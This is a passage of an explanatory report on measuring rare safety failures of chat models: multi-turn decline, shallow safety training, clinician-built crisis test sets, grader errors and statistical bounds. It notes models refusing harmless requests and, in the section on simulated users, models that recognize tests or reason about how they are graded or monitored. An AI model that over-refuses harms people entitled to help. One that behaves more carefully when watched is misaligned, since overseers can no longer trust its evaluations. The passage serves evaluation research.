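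Later replies may also follow the pattern of earlier ones. If a model tends to keep giving unsafe replies after its first, the share of safe replies will fall over the conversation even if the chance of a first unsafe reply stays the same. For GPT-OSS-20B on the medical request, that share fell from 90% to 46% over five replies. If no conversations recovered, about 13% of those still safe would have had to turn unsafe at each reply. At that rate, almost none would be safe by the 51st reply, yet 28% were. So either some conversations recovered or some were much less likely to turn unsafe than others.

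*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its later ones, again on ordinary tasks. The researchers used Laban and Hayashi's method with five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. All five still did worse when instructions came in pieces, by 14 to 22 points out of 100. The researchers then took finished conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgment, kept the user's messages the same, and had the model write its last reply again.

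Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only slightly, from 55.0 to 57.7, because large gains and losses partly offset each other. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. It helped a lot with writing commands for other software and hurt programming. Some of these reversals may be due to chance. When the researchers replaced one reply at a time and repeated 60 of the most influential replacements, only 72% had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

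If bad replies cause later bad ones, a model's performance should decline less in a conversation with only good replies. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, gives some support for this. All the earlier assistant replies in the test had been checked for errors, and scores stayed about the same as the number of turns increased. The conversations were short, though, so the result is little evidence about exchanges with dozens of turns.

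Instructions might also lose influence as more text accumulates around them. To test a remedy, Laban and Hayashi repeated all the earlier pieces of the instruction at every turn. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59 to 65, compared with 93 when it received the full instruction at once. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 50 to 62, compared with 87, so most of the loss remained for both models.

The content of earlier replies seems to matter more than their length. In a subset of 264 conversations, Li and colleagues replaced those replies with either a short acknowledgment or filler as long as the original. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one. Both experiments involved instructions about a task, however. A safety rule in a system prompt might weaken in the same way, but behavior learned in training is not written in the conversation, so repeating instructions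 would not directly test it.

Finally, pressure from the user may matter in itself. Salmani and Lewis found that after about 15 to 20 of the model's replies, the classifier rated around half or more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the model's replies were safe less often and kept getting worse. The later decline therefore can't be due to the user's messages becoming more openly harmful. But the researchers acknowledge that a message that looks harmless on its own can still push toward the original goal. Every conversation included a persistent user, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pressure from that of length. A useful comparison would be an equally long, friendly conversation that ends with the same request.

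Another experiment suggests that the effect of conversation length can depend on what the user says. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) tested models on yes-or-no questions. When conversations contained misleading content, Qwen2.5 became less accurate as they grew longer. It also said "I don't know" less often, so more of its wrong answers sounded confident. DeepSeek, by contrast, improved with length under one of the other setups, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

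### How far into a reply safety training reaches

Some failures within a single reply may occur because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found this pattern in Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. They compared each model's safety-trained version with its base version on harmful answers, measuring how much the two versions' probabilities differed at each token. The differences were large at the start and much smaller later.

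Starting a reply with a refusal can be enough to make a model look safe. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful requests. When researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%, depending on the words. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to as little as 1.0%. Both models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching them to begin with a refusal.

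Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why safety training has little effect beyond the opening of a reply. First, people who write example replies don't naturally write ones that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Second, in reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has little opportunity to correct what comes after one. The same shortage of examples makes other rare failures hard to train away.

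It also helps explain why repeated sampling finds failures. For a reply that goes wrong at the start,

probability of a harmful reply = probability of a bad opening × probability of continuing harmfully

Training that affects only the opening reduces the first factor but leaves the second high. To reduce the second, Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2's chat version further on 256 examples in which a bad beginning is followed by a refusal, along with ordinary harmless requests. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the retrained model went on to give a harmful answer 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%. If one reply in 1,000 opened this way, the overall failure rate would drop from about 1 in 2,400 to about 1 in 36,000. General helpfulness declined slightly, with the model winning 49.5% of comparisons with an older model, down from 51.8%.

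A later paper, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, measured the probability that two base models gave to each next token of a given reply. This probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, both for refusals and for harmful answers, so a reply tends to continue as it began. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that training gets a stronger signal about early tokens because they influence every later prediction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state can distinguish harmful replies more clearly as they get longer, even though its text doesn't reveal this. If so, a model may have the information it needs to stop but fail to use it.

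Researchers have also found ways to make safety training affect more of the reply. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training three models in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and reports that they differ greatly from the base model throughout their replies to safety questions but differ little on general ones. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead keeps the intervention near the start of the reply, but has the model assess the request and decide how to respond before it answers.

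These measurements show that training can change later tokens, but they don't show how much it reduces rare failures in everyday use. Measuring that would require drawing thousands of answers from the same model before and after the deeper training. It is also unclear how shallow the training of today's leading models is. *ShallowDefend* calls current models shallow, but cites Qi and colleagues, who studied models that are now several generations old. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that the evidence comes from selected models and settings.

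### From the laboratory to deployed systems

The safety experiments in this section mostly used open models with between 1 billion and 26 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), which are small compared with the leading commercial systems. One reason is that the shortcut Angell and colleagues used to estimate very low probabilities requires a model's internal weights, which companies rarely share. Larger models may have lower failure rates, but we can't work out how much lower from results on small models.

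The most thorough tests used single messages because testing long conversations takes much more computation. Drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests means generating 3.13 million answers per model. Doing the same for conversations with 51 replies would take about 160 million. Angell and colleagues also left out reasoning models because of the computation required, so it is unknown whether reasoning before answering would remove many of the failures they found.

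The automated graders add uncertainty, especially in long conversations. Salmani and Lewis relied on a single classifier and did not have people check its labels. They note that the increasingly hostile exchange around a reply may influence a classifier that reads the whole conversation. If the classifier scored late replies more harshly as a result, part of the measured decline would come from the grader rather than the model.

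Their simulated user was also unlike most people, because it pursued one of only two requests for up to 50 further messages without giving up. The models had no separate classifier to block bad replies and no feature to suggest a break, so a complete product might have done better. But a person in crisis may never make a forbidden request. They might describe a plan indirectly or ask the model to agree that nobody would miss them, and a model can fail them badly without giving dangerous instructions.

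## Tests on deliberately difficult conversations

Developers and outside researchers also test the leading chat models on hard-case sets of conversations about suicide, delusions and other crises.

### How researchers build a hard-case test set

Testers first define the risk. OpenAI writes detailed guides that describe the signs of a problem such as mania, and good and bad responses to it. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress. Clinicians described what a chatbot should and should not do in 72 scenarios, and the team turned their answers into 22 criteria over 11 rounds of review.

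Clinicians wrote 106 starting scenarios for SAFE-Teen, either from their practice or from imagination, and a second clinician reviewed each one. OpenAI builds its test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly. Its system card for GPT-5.1, a report on the model's tests and risks, describes these cases as close to a worst case. They are typically very long conversations in which an earlier model has already replied badly.

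If researchers write all the user's messages in advance, every model gets the same messages, but they can't adapt to the model's replies. In SAFE-Teen, a language model plays the teenager and adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply, while following a clinician's plan. At certain points the software copies the conversation and continues each copy differently. For example, the teenager might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. This turned the 106 scenarios into 983 versions.

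Finally, a grader compares the responses with a rubric, a list of written criteria. Some rubrics are stricter than others. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card mainly measures whether a response contains anything the company's policies disallow, while SAFE-Teen also counts a missed warning sign as a failure. Clinicians can grade hundreds or thousands of responses, but larger tests usually need an automated grader, which researchers can check against clinicians' grades on a sample.

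### OpenAI's scores in October 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 on three sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each. The table shows the share of responses that an automated grader judged to comply with the desired behavior. The last column shows the drop in failures, calculated from these scores.

| Test set | Old GPT-5 | New GPT-5 | Drop in failures |
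|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The two largest gains came on test sets that did not exist when OpenAI released the old version. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the old version was bound to score low, while the new version did not necessarily share the same weaknesses. The choice of cases therefore probably explains some of the jump from 27% to 92%, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

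Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 responses and found 39% to 52% fewer undesired ones from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. These reductions are smaller than those in the table, but the baseline is different, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from who did the grading.

OpenAI also collected long conversations that were likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The chart that OpenAI published with this result covers requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, a narrower problem than noticing that someone is in danger. This may explain why the figure is higher than the 91% on the main suicide and self-harm set, even though long conversations are supposed to be harder.

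Scores for the same topic can differ within one release. OpenAI's addendum, published the same day, splits self-harm into two rows. The score for intent rose from 87.4% to 93.3%, and the score for instructions from 80.5% to 89.0%. Neither row matches the 77% and 91% in the main announcement, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

### Why a 9% failure score is not a 9% failure rate

The new GPT-5 failed on 9% of the suicide and self-harm set. The set leaves out the many conversations on the subject that models handle easily, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model failed people who mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

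Suppose 2% of real conversations about suicide are as hard as those in the set, and the model fails in 9% of these and 0.1% of the others. Its failure rate across all conversations about suicide would be

0.02 × 9% + 0.98 × 0.1% ≈ 0.28%

If 20% of the conversations were that hard, the rate would be about 1.9%. The test provides only the 9%, and the other numbers have to come from real use.

Test conditions also differ from those in a product. Developers often test the model without its usual safeguards, such as classifiers or crisis banners that could limit the damage from a bad reply. Conversations that already contain an old model's bad replies may also be rare once a better model has replaced it. Stamatis and colleagues found much higher failure rates on published test sets than in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, although they ran the test sets without Ash's separate classifiers.

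The 9% is not an upper limit either, because a model might fail more often on difficulties that the test set's designers had neither imagined nor seen.

### Single messages and longer conversations

In late 2025, Anthropic tested how its Claude models respond to messages about suicide and self-harm without the claude.ai system prompt. One test used single artificial messages, and another used conversations with several turns. The third took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button and had a newer model continue them from the middle. Older Claude models had written the earlier replies, some of them poor. The newer model treats those replies as its own, which makes it harder to change direction. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately.

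| Model | Single message with clear risk | Several turns | Continuing an older model's conversation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

On single messages, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are within 1.5 points of each other, and Sonnet 4.5 is slightly ahead of Opus 4.5. In the longer tests, Opus 4.5 is clearly better than Sonnet 4.5, and both are far better than Opus 4.1. A developer who looked only at single messages would have missed most of the progress between Opus 4.1 and its successors.

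Opus 4.5's failure rate rises from 1.4% on single messages to 14% over several turns, only partly because the conversations are longer. The single-message figure covers only requests with clear risk, where the right response is fairly obvious. The multi-turn test gives a model more ways to fail, because it also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and sharing too much.

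Anthropic separately measured over-refusal using harmless requests on topics such as suicide prevention research. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 each refused 0.075% of them, or about one in 1,300, while Opus 4.1 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 refused none. These requests are easier to recognize as harmless than a novelist's question about a dangerous dose, so models could wrongly refuse ambiguous messages more often.

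Anthropic also had newer models continue old conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Opus 4.5 corrected course appropriately in only 10% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 37% for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 did worse than Sonnet 4.5 on this test, although it was better at recovering a conversation about self-harm.

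### Results from 2026

Anthropic's scores on the several-turn test may not show a trend, because the grading may have changed between models. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately 94% of the time on suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.5 had scored 86%, so the scores fell and then rose sharply in less than a year. The summary attributes the latest improvement to updated graders, which check for things such as referral to crisis services.

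The same summary reports that Mythos Preview rarely refused harmless requests. It refused 0.01% of those related to disordered eating and 0.04% of those related to child safety, down from 0.67% for Opus 4.6.

Newer models did not always do better on harmful or sensitive requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had regressed in some of its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this by updating the claude.ai system prompt and was working on a training fix for future models. Until then, other companies building apps on Fable 5 would have needed to write similar instructions themselves.

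In July, Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5 about equal to Opus 4.8, with one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, but its replies were sometimes too long and detailed in harm-reduction conversations, which aim to make a risky activity less dangerous. Anthropic described the September results for Claude Mythos 5.1 as mixed. The model rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

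OpenAI reported more consistent progress. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across the company's safety evaluations, and was less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats. It also reports significant gains on the evaluations that use conversations about self-harm or violence. Typically no single message in these conversations reveals the danger, so the model has to infer it from the whole exchange.

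OpenAI introduced its current hard sets because models were scoring close to the maximum on its older ones. It warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and test conversations change. The comparison between Astra and Sol is more reliable because both scores appear in the same card. Even so, less than three weeks after publishing that card, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a separate health test, which it had run with the wrong configuration.

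Replacing the conversations in a test set keeps it difficult but makes progress harder to track. A developer could avoid this problem by running the old and new models on both the old and new sets whenever it replaces conversations.

### Warning signs from earlier conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes about warning signs in earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully within and across conversations.

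In long single conversations, safe-response performance on difficult test cases improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. On difficult cases spanning several conversations, the performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI does not give the scores before and after the change, or say whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. A relative gain of 50% could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, which would leave the model failing in most cases, or from 60% to 90%, which would remove three quarters of the failures. A gain of 50 percentage points could mean a rise from 40% to 90%.

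The share of safe responses after the update can't exceed 100%, so if the 50% gain was relative, the original share was at most about 67%. If the gain was in percentage points, the original share was at most 50%. Either way, ChatGPT must have failed in at least a third of these long test conversations about suicide and self-harm before the update.

OpenAI also scored the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations, and the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score could reflect many small errors or a few serious ones, and a serious error might make ChatGPT treat a harmless user as dangerous. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

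### Independent simulations

Developers choose their own tests and rarely include competitors' products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares general chatbots with companion apps, which people use for an ongoing relationship with an artificial character. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency.

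The researchers simulated six users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly person, each at two stages of a crisis: thinking about suicide and planning it. A language model played the user for 20 turns, and each combination of user and stage was repeated ten times with each of eight chatbots. All 960 conversations went through the public products, whereas the developers had tested bare models. An automated grader, GPT-5.4, looked for nine harmful behaviors, such as encouraging hopeless beliefs or discouraging contact with other people. The table shows the share of conversations with at least five instances of these behaviors.

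| Chatbot | Five or more harmful instances |
|---|---:|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best-friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

With 120 conversations per chatbot, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.5 (20 conversations) and Claude Sonnet 5 (12) could be.

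The failure rate also depends on how many harmful instances a conversation must contain to count as a failure. If one is enough, GPT-5.5's rate rises from 16.7% to 48.3%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 10.0% to 46.7%. GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 instances per conversation. If these had been spread at random, about 88% of conversations would have contained at least one, but only 48.3% did, so the instances were concentrated in certain conversations.

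SAFE-Teen tested more models, but through programming interfaces rather than the finished products. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. About half included a system prompt stating that the user was a teenager and telling the chatbot to prioritize safety. The failure rate was 43.3% without this prompt and 24.9% with it. Without the prompt, failure rates for individual chatbots ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

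These rates are high partly because a chatbot was counted as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's versions, of which there were about nine. In one comparison of matched conversations without the prompt, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% when they declined it.

The effect of the teen-aware prompt varied by type of failure. It reduced failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, although many of the responses that no longer failed met the criterion only partly. Failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. It seems easier to instruct a model to avoid a behavior than to get it to notice indirect signs.

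Without the prompt, failure rates also rose when a teenager kept pushing after the chatbot had set a limit, by about 12 percentage points each for mental health diagnosis and help with substance misuse.

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, the remaining simulation study, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) collected 18 reported cases of harm involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. They varied the user's age, gender and income to produce 2,160 scenarios, and wrote user messages that followed a worsening crisis. They ran the scenarios on four models, and an automated grader classified each reply as improving the situation, worsening it or making no difference.

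On average, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of its replies. The figure was 57.2% for Gemma 3 27B, 43.8% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 25.8% for Euryale, which people often use for role-play. Across all the models, about 55% of non-neutral replies made the situation worse in homicide and addiction scenarios, compared with 34% in suicide scenarios and 23% in depression scenarios. The researchers suggest that models have had more training on crises that are easy to recognize.

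GPT-5 also did worse when the signs were subtle. It worsened the situation in 20.8% of replies at the earliest stage of a crisis, but only 6.9% at the fourth. In the companion-chatbot study, GPT-5.5 did worse with users who were thinking about suicide than with those who were planning it. But Grok 4.3 did worse at the planning stage, where all conversations had five or more harmful instances, compared with 65% at the thinking stage.

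A model can recognize that a user is at risk and still reply harmfully. Liao and colleagues found that Grok recognized the user's risk in 85.0% of conversations, yet it was among the most harmful chatbots. Mock and colleagues examined the reasoning that nine models wrote before replying. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it noted the risk but did not plan every necessary step, and 14% when it noted the risk and planned every step. Some of this difference may arise because risks that are easy to notice are also easier to handle. Still, training that targets only recognition would probably leave many failures.

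Such tests are good at revealing large differences between models and at identifying the kinds of conversation that cause trouble. They can't show how often failures happen in real use, and results can vary widely even within one family of models. In the simulations based on real cases, GPT-5 improved the situation in more than 70% of replies for every type of harm, including psychosis. On OpenAI's psychosis and mania set, the August version of GPT-5 scored 27%. Differences in model version and grading rules may explain some of this gap, and so may OpenAI's choice of cases that its models had already handled badly.

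### Disagreement between clinicians

OpenAI reported that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, but this includes agreement by chance. Two clinicians who each labeled 80% of responses desirable at random would agree on 68% of them, and if they each labeled 50% desirable, they would agree on half. The same level of agreement can therefore be weak or fairly good, depending on the share of responses the clinicians labeled desirable.

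Statistical measures such as Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, had five psychologists look for signs of danger in 662 simulated conversations. The psychologists mostly agreed on whether someone was at risk (alpha was 0.79 for whole conversations), but agreed less on when this became clear (0.60 for individual turns). When they disagreed about the timing, they were about two turns apart on average. A rubric that requires a crisis referral at a particular turn could therefore fail a model whose referral some clinicians would consider timely.

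The same psychologists judged whether the models' responses to danger were proportionate. A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters estimated that GPT-5-chat escalated properly 62.9% of the time without an added safeguard, but this estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 27.9% to 85.9%. With the safeguard, the estimate was 88.5%. Nine of the paper's ten authors work for Sword Health, which developed the safeguard.

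### Errors by automated graders

For SAFE-Teen, ten clinicians reviewed 30 conversations. The automated grader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the majority view on 91% of the decisions where at least two clinicians agreed, but most of these decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 decisions about the quality of a response, alpha was only 0.66. For the companion-chatbot study, six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions, but this review doesn't test whether the grader applied them correctly.

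Grading errors matter more as models improve. Suppose a grader catches 90% of bad responses and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If a model fails 9% of the time, the grader will flag about 10.8% of its responses, which is fairly close to the true rate. If a better model fails 1% of the time, the grader will flag about 3.9% of its responses, and roughly three quarters of those will be fine. The measured failure rate would be about 64% lower for the better model, although the true rate would be about 89% lower.

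The information a grader receives can also affect its ratings. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave their grader, GPT-5-mini, one exchange at a time so that earlier replies would not influence the rating. But a reply that seems reasonable alone may be harmful after ten similar ones. The grader also received a description of the harmful outcome the scenario was based on, which could have made it more likely to rate replies as harmful.

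A grader may also favor models from its own company. In the simulations based on real cases, GPT-5 wrote the user messages, GPT-5-mini graded the replies, and GPT-5 came first. The graders in the other two studies may also have favored their own company's models, but not enough to put them first. A GPT model graded the companion-chatbot conversations, but Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of harm. A Claude model graded SAFE-Teen, but GPT-6.1 Sol had the lowest failure rate without the added prompt.

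### Simulated users and models that recognize a test

Simulated people may not behave like real ones. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager chosen for SAFE-Teen as "very realistic" in seven of 12 assessments and "mostly realistic" in the other five, but no teenagers checked the messages. The simulated conversations lasted at most 20 exchanges, whereas some real users talk to a chatbot for months.

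When researchers write the user's messages in advance, the user can't react to the model's replies. In the simulations based on real cases, the user's crisis worsened as scripted, however good the replies were. The researchers could judge whether a reply seemed helpful, but not whether it would have changed what the person did next. An adaptive user can calm down or leave, but then two models may face different conversations, and a model that responds well early on may never be tested on the hardest part.

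A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave more carefully than usual. In the Astra system card, OpenAI describes models that reason about how they will be graded or monitored, and lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment evaluations. Those evaluations examine whether a model stays within its authorized limits, not how it responds to a person in distress. But a model could also recognize a simulated crisis, for example if the user explains everything too neatly.

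If that happened, scores on hard-case sets would be too favorable, even though the difficult cases make them worse than scores from everyday use. Starting from real conversations, as Anthropic did, removes some of the artificial clues but may add others, because a new model might detect that the earlier replies are unlike its own.

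## Estimating failure rates too low to observe directly

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 difficult conversations and finds no failures. The model may never fail in such conversations, or it may fail too rarely for 1,000 tests to catch. A simple calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be, and researchers have developed other methods for estimating rates too low to measure by counting failures.

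### What a test without failures shows

If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A model with a 1% failure rate would pass 1,000 tests in a row only about once in 23,000 attempts, so a developer who sees 1,000 clean tests can rule that rate out. The developer can't rule out a rate of 0.1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests 37% of the time.

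By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would have given the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible is therefore the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives *n* × log(1 − *p*) = log 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, log(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*.

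The table applies this to the invented chat service described earlier, which has 100,000 difficult conversations a day.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 2.95% | 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

After 1,000 clean tests, the service could still be failing 300 people a day. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tests. These are upper limits, so the true rate may be much lower or zero. If the true rate were above the limit, a clean result would come up less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that there is a 5% chance of the rate being above the limit.

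Testing difficult conversations directly greatly reduces the number of tests needed. In the example, one conversation in 1,000 is difficult and the service never fails in the others, so 1,000 difficult conversations tested without a failure put an upper limit of about 3 in a million on the overall failure rate. Randomly chosen conversations would require a million tests without a failure to reach the same limit. But the developer has to know how common difficult conversations are, and the test conversations have to be a fair sample of them.

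A single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need roughly 470,000 tests instead of 300,000 to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. After fixing that failure, the developer needs to test the model on new conversations to bring the limit back down. Rerunning the same tests doesn't lower it, because the developer has now adjusted the model to pass them.

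If an automated grader misses 10% of failures, the limit rises only slightly, to about 3.3/*n*. False alarms are more of a nuisance. A grader that wrongly flags one good response in 10,000 would flag about 30 in a run of 300,000, and someone would have to check each of them before calling the run clean.

### When the tests are too similar

The formula multiplies by (1 − *p*) once for every test, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Suppose the 1,000 test conversations are 50 scenarios, each in 20 slightly different versions, and a model that handles one version of a scenario always handles the other 19. The developer has then effectively run 50 tests, so the limit is 5.8% instead of 0.3%, or 5,800 failures a day instead of 300.

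The SAFE-Teen test set described earlier has 983 versions of 106 starting scenarios. If a chatbot had passed all of them, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 0.3% if the versions were independent, but 2.8% if versions of the same scenario always passed or failed together. The correct limit would probably be between the two, since even an ordinary paraphrase can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. A cautious developer would use the higher limit, which counts each scenario as a single test.

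A thousand clean answers to the same message put an upper bound of about 0.3% on that message's elicitation probability, but they provide little information about any other message. One clean answer to each of 1,000 different messages instead bounds the average elicitation probability across the population the messages were drawn from. Repeated sampling on ordinary messages would never expose a problem like Model A's in the earlier example.

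### The first attempts at low-probability estimation

When the failure rate is far below 1/*n*, a test of *n* inputs almost always finds no failures. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that this result can't distinguish a rate of 1 in 10 billion from one 10 billion times lower. They introduced low-probability estimation for language models, building on earlier work on image recognition.

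Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three tiny models with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model, given a string of random tokens, would rank a particular token as the most probable next one. They found the true rates, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, by running the models on more than 4 billion inputs per setting. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs.

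The best methods used importance sampling, which draws more of the cases likely to show the rare event and then corrects the estimate for this. A second approach fitted a statistical distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolated from it. This was less accurate but still beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in it because, unlike importance sampling, it can give an estimate without finding an input that causes the event. For some systems, such an input is practically impossible to find.

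*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* later compared methods on the same kind of small model. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling over inputs often found no example and returned an estimate of zero. The best method depended on how the researchers scored errors. When they penalized underestimates and overestimates about equally, a new method with less bias usually scored best. When they penalized underestimates much more, the older extrapolation method could score best because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release might reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the failure rate.

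These experiments differ greatly from chat safety problems. The inputs were random tokens, and the "failure" was a single token, which a simple filter could block.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers instead of its inputs. They keep the request fixed and create a deliberately less safe version of the model, which gives harmful answers much more often. They draw answers from this version, have a grader label them, and give each harmful answer a weight that corrects for how often the real model would have produced it:

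estimate = [*h*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₁)/*q*(*x*₁) + … + *h*(*x*ₖ) × *p*(*x*ₖ)/*q*(*x*ₖ)] / *k*

Here *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are the *k* sampled answers, *p*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the real model, and *q*(*x*) is its probability under the less safe version. The grader's label *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. An answer that the less safe version gives 1,000 times as often as the real model therefore has a weight of 1/1,000. On average, the estimate equals the real model's elicitation probability, provided the less safe version can produce every harmful answer that the real model can.

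Suppose the real model has only two possible harmful answers to a request, with a combined probability of 1 in 10,000, and the researchers draw 500 answers from the less safe version.

| Answer | Probability, real model | Probability, less safe version | Weight | Expected number in 500 | Number × weight, if harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.2 | 0.0004 | 100 | 0.04 |
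| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.01 |
| All safe answers | 0.9999 | 0.6 | about 1.67 | 300 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct probability. If the sample happened to contain 110 copies of answer A and 95 of answer B, the estimate would be 0.000107, which is still close. If the 500 answers came from the real model instead, none would be harmful about 95% of the time.

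Real answers are much longer, and the ratio *p*/*q* multiplies over every token, so the weights vary far more than in this example. To limit this, Angell and colleagues keep the less safe version close to the real model, for instance by blending the two models' probabilities at each token. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests, then use those settings for all the requests.

On the 313 harmful requests, importance-sampling estimates from 1,000 answers generally agreed with direct counts from 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling for the same accuracy, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. It also worked for sycophancy and hallucination on harmless but leading questions, and helped most when the unwanted answers were rare.

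The direct counts are rough. If 10 of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated probability is 0.1%, but the 95% range runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. More importantly, the comparison of individual requests excludes those with no harmful answers among the 10,000, which were about 82% of requests for Olmo 3 7B. The method is therefore well tested down to roughly 1 in 10,000, but not far below. Angell and colleagues confirmed many of their high estimates for paraphrased requests by drawing new answers, but checking Phi-4's estimate of 5 in a trillion the same way would take trillions of answers.

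### How importance sampling can go wrong

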